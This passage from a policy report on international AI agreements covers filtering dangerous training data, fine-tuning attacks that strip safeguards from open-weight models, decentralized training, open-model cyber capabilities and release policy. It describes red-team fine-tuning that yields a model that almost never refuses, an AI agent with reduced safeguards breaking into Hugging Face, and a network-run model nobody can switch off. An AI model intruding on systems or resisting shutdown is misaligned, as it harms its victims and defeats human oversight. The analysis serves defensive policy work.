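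The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the standard test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

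The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't weaken them either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading alternative that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Modifiers who mean no harm could therefore adapt a filtered model without accidentally making it dangerous.

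The filtered models still had an important weakness, because they could understand and use an answer if someone gave them a passage containing it. A search tool might therefore make up for the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking helped with that problem, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The researchers also tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by training models on false information about biological threats, but this didn't help and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

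Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs many specific facts to help with a weapon but almost none to be rude or obedient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. Such a refusal is a disposition rather than knowledge, so a modifier could probably train it out of an open model as easily as any other disposition.

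The barrier is also modest in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount". Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour per chip. It used about 1/600 of the compute needed to count as a new model under the one-third rule, so someone could train for much longer and still stay well within the Commission's limit.

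The best hope is that suitable text is harder to get than chips. The test questions and accompanying documents in this experiment cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need. A state weapons programme could presumably produce its own, so filtering mainly restrains amateurs, who are also the hardest people to reach with treaties and licences.

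The method may not suit every danger. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore an interesting test on a far larger model, but its value depends on how the model behaves after others fine-tune it.

### Testing for the worst case

A developer releasing a model can assume that its safeguards won't survive and ask how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked the larger model, which has about 120 billion weights.

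OpenAI's researchers imagined a skilled attacker with good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could fine-tune gpt-oss extensively but not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they produced a version that almost never refused a request and kept its general abilities. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared them with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

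In biology, the modified model did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and one point better on the other. On tests by an outside organisation, SecureBio, the two were about equal. Human experts remained better at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, extra training made little difference. Without hints, neither the modified model nor o3 solved any of the exercises that simulated an attack on a whole network. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which training on hacking could not fix.

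According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the modified versions did not reach High capability. OpenAI also found that other open models already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so releasing it would add little risk.

These were serious tests, but a company with an interest in the release designed most of them and judged the results. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training data were limited and they gave the model only simple tools. They also did not try training the model on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. That filtering had no visible effect on the model's scores, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The results may have differed because the teams removed different amounts of text.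 OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets, whereas O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much rather than too little.

The favourable result also depended on gpt-oss being too weak to do serious damage, not on a safeguard that modifiers couldn't remove. That reason stops applying as models improve. The leading open models of late 2026 are far more capable than o3 was, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

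Worst-case testing is still the most promising of these approaches for a releaser that wants to make a commitment it can keep. The releaser could commit to fine-tuning each model as an attacker would and withholding the weights if the result crossed an agreed threshold. This commitment would concern the releaser's own conduct, and an inspector could check it before release. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the company behind the GLM models, argue that such thresholds should be stricter for open models than for closed ones, because a company that keeps control of its model can still restrict access if it has misjudged the danger. Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

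If the threshold only required releasers to show that a new model was not much more dangerous than the open models already available, each new model could add a little danger and still pass. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step. An agreement would therefore also need a fixed limit, and the releaser would have to meet it with the model's safeguards removed.

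## Training a model with no developer in charge

If every releaser agreed to withhold dangerous weights, diffuse developers would have to use older models or build new ones themselves. According to Premise 4, they can build or modify models capable enough to defeat an agreement's purpose. The claim that they can build such models is easier to test than it was a few years ago, because several groups have now trained language models over the ordinary internet.

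Such a project supports the argument only if it produces a model good enough to matter and does so with nobody in charge. If somebody is in charge, governments can negotiate with that person or order the project to stop.

Distributed training spreads the work across many places, but one owner still controls it. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train the most advanced models this way, so a government would have few companies to watch. Even a project that pools many people's machines without a central server may depend on an organisation to manage them.

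### Why slow connections used to rule this out

The simplest way to train a model on several machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each machine calculates how to adjust the weights. The machines then average their adjustments, so all the copies stay identical, and move on to the next batch. In a data centre, chips exchange these adjustments several times a second over special cables.

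Home internet connections are far too slow for computers to exchange a full set of adjustments to a large model's weights at every training step. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the example of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. One exchange over a connection of 60 megabits a second would take about eight days. Training the model takes about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last some 5,000 years.

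The main solution is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the machines average their changes. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some computation, but Douillard's team found that the final model was only slightly worse. Exchanging updates 500 times less often would cut the 5,000 years to ten.

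Developers also make each exchange smaller. A machine can send only its largest adjustments, round them to a few possible values, and save whatever it left out for a later exchange.

The drift gets worse as more machines join. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 machines would need six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

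Another approach is to split the model so that each machine holds only a few of its layers and passes its results to the next. People with a single graphics card can then help train a model too large to fit on it. This works better for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data the machines send but quadruples the calculation they do between messages.

Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across separate machines. Most of the work is having the model attempt tasks, and each machine can do that on its own and send back the finished attempts.

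These methods have changed expert opinion. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training one of the most advanced models on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. In a later review, Epoch AI concluded that it was technically feasible and that collecting enough chips would be the harder problem.

### What the projects have built

The table lists the main projects in order. The last column gives each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, on which guessing would score 25%. The computation figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are calculated at six operations per weight per token.

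| Project | Weights | FLOP | Coordinator | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Prime Intellect | 32.7% |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Not comparable, since it started from a finished model | Prime Intellect | Not compared |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Nous Research | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Covenant AI | 67.1% |
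| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | About 3 × 10²² | Pluralis Research | Not compared |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), who built the model that did best, report the scores in *Covenant-72B*. The early models scored poorly. INTELLECT-1 did worse than Llama 2 7B, a smaller model that Meta had released in 2023, and Consilience did no better than guessing. But Consilience was still in training, and it nearly matched INTELLECT-1 on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

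INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning and more than 800 machines to try to improve QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) presents this as the first large experiment of its kind. Later tests cited by Kryś and colleagues suggested that the resulting model was slightly worse than QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues caution that the cause may be how people were doing reinforcement learning generally, rather than spreading the work over the internet.

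Covenant-72B was an advance. The participants' machines trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent only about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which the software had compressed more than 146-fold. The model scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6%), which had used nearly twice as much computation. But Llama 2 was nearly three years old by then, and developers had since learned a lot about choosing training data. *ImportAI 449*, an outside assessment from Import AI, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 but that "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

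The rules let anyone join, but hardly any hobbyists could afford to. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent.

Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular picture of volunteers with home computers. It was trained over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The network processed text at 63% of the rate of a data centre with the same computing power, and the model learned almost as well as one trained conventionally. This is good evidence that the method works, but the model is tiny by current standards.

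*Orion-100B*, a later announcement by Steffen Cruz, describes a model of 100 billion weights that the company Macrocosmos trained over the internet in 2026. The model is larger than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days because of the cost, when the run had used about 700 times less computation than Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos also chose all 48 chips itself, in five American data centres, and did not yet let outsiders join.

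Marin, an open research project, started a much larger run in August 2026. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, and plans to train it on 18 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B and more than the Scher draft would allow for any new model. Anyone can follow the run online, but the project still has a principal, because one organisation, Open Athena, is in charge of the run. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), a single foundation donated the computing power, and the main stage of training would end on 1 December.

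### Who could have signed

Prime Intellect could have signed an agreement covering INTELLECT-1, because it approved the participants. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) thanks companies such as Hugging Face alongside people known only by names like "kiteman" and "@oldmankotaro". A government wouldn't have needed to find these people to stop the run. Prime Intellect no longer approved participants individually for INTELLECT-2, but it still coordinated their work. Nous Research was in a similar position with Consilience, because only approved participants could join.

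Pluralis let strangers join the run, but Avraham and colleagues write that it "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". The company ran the program that admitted new machines. It kept the first and last parts of the model on its own computers, and only its machines averaged the updates. Pluralis could therefore have made a promise about the run and kept it by switching those machines off.

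Covenant-72B is a harder case because its coordinator, Covenant AI, did not own the network it used. Former Google engineer Jacob Steeves founded that network, Bittensor, in 2019. It pays people in its own cryptocurrency for AI work (Fortune, 2025). Bittensor consists of many projects called subnets, and Covenant AI ran the one that trained the model. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in a typical round. Covenant AI developed the software that scored their work and selected which updates to include.

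In April 2026, a month after announcing the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Three people controlled upgrades to the network, and *'It is decentralization theatre'* (The Block, 2026) reports an accusation by Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, that Bittensor co-founder Steeves effectively controlled those three. Dare also said that Steeves had cut off payments to Covenant AI's subnets and made changes whenever he liked. Steeves denied being able to stop payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens, and that this affected the payments just as any other holder's sale would. He did not answer the charge about who controlled upgrades, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

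The project that came closest to building a useful model had identifiable people in charge of important parts of it, whether or not Dare was right. A government could have approached Covenant AI about this one model, or the three people who controlled upgrades. If Dare was right, it could also have gone to Steeves for a promise about the whole network.

However, a promise from Covenant AI might not have lasted. The subnet still existed after the company left, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a far larger model there without the people who built the subnet. Steeves predicted that the departure would produce the first subnets to run "headless". A subnet that could train a model with no one in charge would satisfy premise 2, but Steeves made this prediction during a public quarrel.

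Prime Intellect and Pluralis have also published their training software, so other people could use their methods even if both companies signed an agreement. This is one reason the Scher draft would restrict research on such methods. Those people would still need someone to choose the data, admit participants and deal with failures, which a company has done every time so far.

### How soon such projects could catch up

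In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest company runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. But the internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and the company runs about fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. If both trends continued, the time needed to close it would be:

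ln(1000) / ln(20/5) = 6.91 / 1.39 ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which implies a gap of about 2,000. The difference is minor for figures this rough, and either estimate puts the date between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long. Projects can grow 20-fold a year while they are small because plenty of unused chips are available. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the time, and the largest data centres held less than 2% of them. Chip owners may not agree to contribute, so Epoch AI looked at the largest networks people have assembled.

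Folding@home volunteers lent their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak in 2020, the network was faster than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days of training, roughly what models of GPT-4's generation needed. Bitcoin participants, unlike these volunteers, earn money, and they have built equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum spent on AI hardware might support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

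The table uses Epoch AI's growth rates to calculate how far behind the companies such networks would still be when they reached those sizes.

| If growth stops at the scale of | Growth from the 2025 level | Time needed at 20-fold a year | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| folding@home | About 50-fold | 1.3 years | About 160-fold |
| Bitcoin | About 5,000-fold | 2.8 years | About 20-fold |

Even a network as large as Bitcoin's would therefore stop growing before it caught up, and the gap would then widen again by a factor of five each year. Epoch AI thinks the rapid growth could last three to six years, longer than the table allows. Growth could last that long within the same limits only if it slowed down, which would leave the networks even further behind. Kryś and colleagues point out that companies can also adopt any method that works well.

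Alexander Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, is much more optimistic about how much computing power such networks could gather. Long, who works at Pluralis, agrees that volunteers alone will never be enough, but argues that a network that pays its participants could attract far more. Machines on the Bitcoin network, which pays its miners, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But electricity is a misleading measure, because AI equipment costs far more per watt. Epoch AI estimates that all of Bitcoin's equipment is worth about as much as a single one-gigawatt AI site. Bitcoin miners' specialised machines also can't train a model, so a network would have to persuade people to buy or lend different ones.

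Growth in 2026 seems to have been slower than the trend. The largest training runs over the internet that Epoch AI counted had used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so another 20-fold increase would have meant a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, which was already in training when Epoch AI wrote, used less than a twentieth of that, and Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B used even less. The trillion-weight run planned on Bittensor might change this. It would be unwise to assume that the 20-fold growth is continuing, although a trend that depends on a handful of projects can easily have a slow year.

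If an agreement stopped the companies' most advanced systems from growing, internet projects could close a 1,000-fold gap in ln(1000) / ln(20), or 2.3 years, at their earlier pace of 20-fold growth a year. They would still need a network far larger than folding@home, and government controls on chip sales could make one harder to assemble. A low fixed limit would be easier to exceed. A network the size of folding@home could exceed the Scher draft's limit on new models about 20 times over, if its machines were suited to training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that dispersed hardware could weaken rules that rely on finding large clusters, and recommends countermeasures that include tracking chips and using whistleblowing and forensic accounting to guard against illicit training.

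For now, people who want a capable model have little reason to use decentralized training, because they can download a far better model than Covenant-72B from a company. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to matter most if companies stop publishing their weights, which some agreements would call for.

### The No-Off Problem

A network that did manage without a coordinator would also create what Long calls the "No-Off Problem", in which many people have trained a model together and none of them can switch it off.

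In the design Long describes, the network divides a model among its participants so nobody holds all the weights. Participants own the model in proportion to the computing power they contributed, and customers pay to use it. If one participant leaves, others who hold the same part take over. The model keeps running as long as enough machines remain to cover every part, so it would stop only if nearly all the participants left within a short time.

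Contributors' incentives discourage them from leaving. Suppose a thousand people earn money from a model and a government warns that it is dangerous. Each of them can see that quitting on their own would achieve nothing and lose them the income. If some do leave, new people may want their places. Long adds that a sufficiently capable model might persuade people to contribute more machines, and considers the problem the most serious long-term risk of the approach.

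A network like Long's could serve many users from scattered machines, with no single operator whom a court could order to stop. With open weights, by contrast, nobody can recall a published model, but each person who runs a copy can stop that copy, and serving many users takes equipment that is mostly in large data centres.

Long mentions one possible way to stop a dangerous training run. If the network only spot-checked its participants' work, outsiders might be able to join and deliberately contribute bad results, at great expense. Better checking would make the network more reliable but would also remove that option. Long thinks the only option left might then be to disrupt the communications infrastructure itself.

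Even so, Long argues that such networks would make AI safer overall, because everyone could see what data and methods went into a model, and people who owned it together would have less reason to race one another. Since nobody could extract the weights, people couldn't remove the safeguards at home, as some do with open models. Changes would need the participants' collective approval.

That last advantage would help an agreement, because it would remove the problem of private fine-tuning. But it depends on the weights staying inside the network and on participants voting responsibly when their income is at stake. A network that can approve changes by a binding vote could also consent to an agreement, and could perhaps vote to shut its model down. In Long's design, though, a minority large enough to hold every part of the model could ignore the vote and keep the model running.

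None of the projects in the table has this problem yet. Covenant AI published its model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an ordinary open-weight model, and Pluralis-8B could not have finished training without the company's own machines. Pluralis intends to remove that dependence. Avraham and colleagues describe their general goal as a protocol that works without central orchestration. Governments may therefore have a better chance of finding someone to negotiate with now than later.

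## How far outsiders can defeat an agreement

Some developers will stay outside any agreement governments negotiate. The truth of premise 4, that these developers can defeat the agreement's purpose, depends on what that purpose is.

### What one outsider can undo

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts the public goods that countries share by whose effort decides the result:

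- Single best effort: one country, or a small group, can provide the good for everyone, for example by deflecting an asteroid.
- Weakest link: the result depends on whoever does least. Smallpox could have returned from any country that still had cases.
- Aggregate effort: everyone's contributions add up, as with cuts in greenhouse gases.

Treaties are poorly suited to providing weakest-link goods. These goods need every country to take part, but joining a treaty is voluntary, as Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The volume's preface suggests that smallpox may have been eradicated only because Sudan's long civil war happened to pause, a pause the World Health Organization could not have ordered.

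Barrett devised these types for governments, but they also help to show how much damage a developer outside an AI agreement could do.

| Aim of the agreement | Type | What one outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever releases dangerous weights | Weakest link | Defeat it alone |
| The most advanced systems improve more slowly | Weakest link, but only among those able to build such systems | Nothing, unless it can reach that level |
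| Less misuse in total | Aggregate effort | Reduce the benefit somewhat |

Decentralized developers pose the least threat to the second aim, slowing the frontier. Models trained over the internet are still so far behind the companies' best models that another hundred such projects would not advance the frontier, but a single large company outside the agreement could. An agreement to slow the frontier therefore needs a few particular members much more than it needs many members.

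How much outsiders weaken an agreement's effect on the total amount of misuse depends on how easily people can switch to their models. Suppose criminals carry out 100 AI-assisted attacks a year, 80 of them with models from companies that later sign an agreement, and the agreement blocks half of those 80. If the blocked criminals give up, attacks fall by 40. If half of them switch to an outsider's model, attacks fall by only 20, so the agreement loses half its effect but still prevents a fifth of all attacks.

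### The unilateralist's curse

The outsider who defeats an agreement may have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if any member of a group can take a harmful step alone, the group will take it too often, even if every member wants what is best for the world.

In their model, each actor estimates the value of some step, such as publishing a model's weights, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. When the step is harmful, most actors see that and hold back. But the most optimistic actor decides the outcome, and a larger group is likely to contain someone more optimistic.

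If each of n actors independently goes ahead with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the model, p depends on how harmful the step is and how large the errors in estimating its value tend to be. For a step with a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five.

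One example from Bostrom and colleagues is *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all four had kept it secret. The magazine's staff pieced the mechanism together and decided that publishing it would do more good than harm.

The risk that someone releases a dangerous model grows with the number of actors, even if each is very cautious. If each has only a 1% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one does is 9.6% with 10 actors, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. These figures support premise 4 less strongly than they appear to, because they rest on two assumptions that fit AI developers poorly.

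Developers read the same safety tests and face many of the same laws and commercial pressures, so their errors tend to coincide. Suppose that nine times out of ten the danger is so obvious that nobody would release the model, and that the tenth time each developer has a 10% chance of releasing it. Each developer's average chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 developers releases it is about 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if they decided independently. Adding another 400 developers would hardly change the 10% figure.

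The formula also assumes that all n actors can act, but only a handful of companies build the leading open models. Suppose ten companies could build a dangerous model, and an agreement covering eight of them cuts each member's chance of releasing it from 1% to 0.1%. The chance that at least one company releases it falls from 9.6% to 2.8%, and the two outsiders account for most of the remaining risk.

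So many modifiers already remove safeguards from public models that it is practically certain some will keep doing so. An agreement cannot work if it depends on every modifier showing restraint, so it has to govern what the companies release.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning actors hold back enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They could pool their evidence or accept a majority vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year agreed on safety guidelines. Actors who cannot communicate could each require a higher estimate of an action's value before going ahead, or imagine how the group would vote and follow the result. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse does not afflict every kind of agent, because those who allow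 for their own fallibility already act more cautiously.

An imaginary vote is one of the few remedies a leaderless group could use, since nobody has to organise it. But it restrains only people who care about the common good and doubt their own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, by this test, Daniel Ellsberg seemingly should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American record of the Vietnam War. A developer who thinks a few companies have too much control over AI might see releasing a model as similar to Ellsberg's leak.

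The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one party can block something useful. For example, if negotiators tried to leave no outsiders by writing a treaty that takes effect only once every country has ratified it, any single country could block the treaty.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The British estimate that open models are four to seven months behind in cyber skills comes from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI tested two open models, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the closed model that had performed about as well as each. The lag is the time between the closed model's release and the open model's.

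The test included 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM 5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The researchers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM 5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

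AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from a few simulations. The researchers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. They also warned that they could not predict from their figures whether open models would match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

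Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but did not close it. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM 5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. When the testers asked it to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so about 20 times. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 solved some tasks in a long and difficult hacking test on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved tasks in that test in early 2026.

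The most recent cyber figure is from October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. That puts it six to seven months behind closed models, between those from March (157) and April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests. Epoch AI and AISI used different methods, so the two results do not show that the gap has grown, but they give little reason to think it is still shrinking.

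The best open model is closer on general ability. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights and 93 days behind on 3 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

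| What was compared | Date | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM 5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM 5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | Leading open models | 4.4 months |
| Index of cyber skills (Mantell and Stewart) | October 2026 | GLM 5.3 | 6–7 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
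| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

Moonshot says it cut K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, so its general score is a poor guide to what it could do in an attack. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

Every model in the table comes from a company. The figures therefore measure how quickly outsiders receive new abilities while companies keep publishing weights, not how quickly decentralized developers could produce those abilities themselves. If the companies stopped publishing, the lag would grow as long as the closed models kept improving.

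Averages can also make a weaker model look safer than it is. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, whereas the best closed models managed six or seven. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and at Kimi K3's rate, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one. The simulated network had no defenders, and real ones might notice the failed attempts. Further attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

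### What one more release adds

Companies often defend a release by pointing to its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, traces this marginal-risk test to Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that one can judge an open model's risk only by comparing it with its substitutes.

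Judging a release by how much danger it adds makes sense for a company deciding alone, but it can undermine an agreement. Suppose ten companies, nine of them signatories, could each release an equally dangerous model. The first release adds all of the danger. If the outsider releases first, the other nine models would add very little, so each would pass the test. That one release would give every signatory a respectable reason to leave. Negotiators could limit the damage by agreeing beforehand that an outsider's release frees members to match that model but not to go beyond it.

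Applying the test well also requires knowing how much harm people do with the open models already available. Much of the recent evidence concerns what a model can do in experiments. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, examined the period between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' machines, when anyone can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Running offline, GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers couldn't do the same with Chrome.

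Open models can also help defend against closed ones, as an incident in July 2026 showed. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later said that the agent was mainly an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face first asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, but they refused because the records contained real attack code. Its staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model, on their own machines. Commey, who recounts the case, cautions that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work. Nor has anyone measured how much harm comes from attackers who depend on public releases.

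### Whom withholding delays

Commey uses a mathematical model to ask whether withholding an AI system delays the right people. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights or find a substitute. Many defenders, such as small organisations and volunteers who maintain software, cannot do either as easily. Opportunists use whatever is freely available.

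The model assumes that attackers and defenders each obtain a substitute for the system at a constant rate. If a group's rate is λ per year, the probability that it still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the system gives the group access immediately, so e^(−λt) is also the share of the system's usefulness that release adds for the group at that date. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release therefore adds 39% of the system's usefulness for these attackers, 50% for defenders, and nearly all of it for opportunists with no other source.

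If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do and the system is equally useful to both, withholding it hurts defenders more than attackers. Whether release is better overall depends on how much harm the opportunists do, how well defenders use the system, and how much it matters that nobody can recall the weights. Commey compared four policies under the baseline assumptions and 2,048 other combinations.

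| Policy | Score at the baseline | How often it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, public release later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. They also depend heavily on the input ranges. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. Within the original ranges, it was best in 2.5% of the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of the quarter with the most.

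The baseline ranking is also fragile because it depends on how heavily the model discounts the future. The discount rate is 0.35 a year, and the best delay before public release is 1.72 years. Postponing an irreversible loss by that long reduces its weight by 45%, which is worth about 0.17 on the model's scale. The delay policy's lead over immediate release with safeguards is only 0.045. The ranking is therefore unreliable for anyone who thinks a catastrophe in two years would be nearly as bad as one today.

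The model also fits one company's decision to withhold better than an agreement among several. It assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which rules out a single event that supplies everyone at once, such as an outsider's release. Commey counts releases by competitors and foreign companies among the ways to get a substitute, so an agreement that stopped several companies from releasing would slow attackers as well as defenders. That would weaken the argument against withholding.

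### Time for defences

An agreement that outsiders will eventually defeat can still succeed if people use the delay to protect themselves. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

Commey's model gives a way to estimate whether the delay is long enough. Suppose selected defenders get a system τ years before the public does, and put protection in place at a rate μ. The chance that a defender finishes before public release, and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute at rate λ, is:

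μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With the baseline rate for attackers, the formula gives:

| Defender's average time to put protection in place | Six months' head start | 1.72 years' head start |
|---|---|---|
| About five months | 60% | 72% |
| Two years | 18% | 32% |

Slow defenders would gain more from working faster than from having their head start more than tripled, because attackers keep looking for substitutes in the meantime. An agreement that gives defenders half a year, roughly the present lag in cyber skills, would help a well-staffed software company much more than a hospital that updates its computers every few years.

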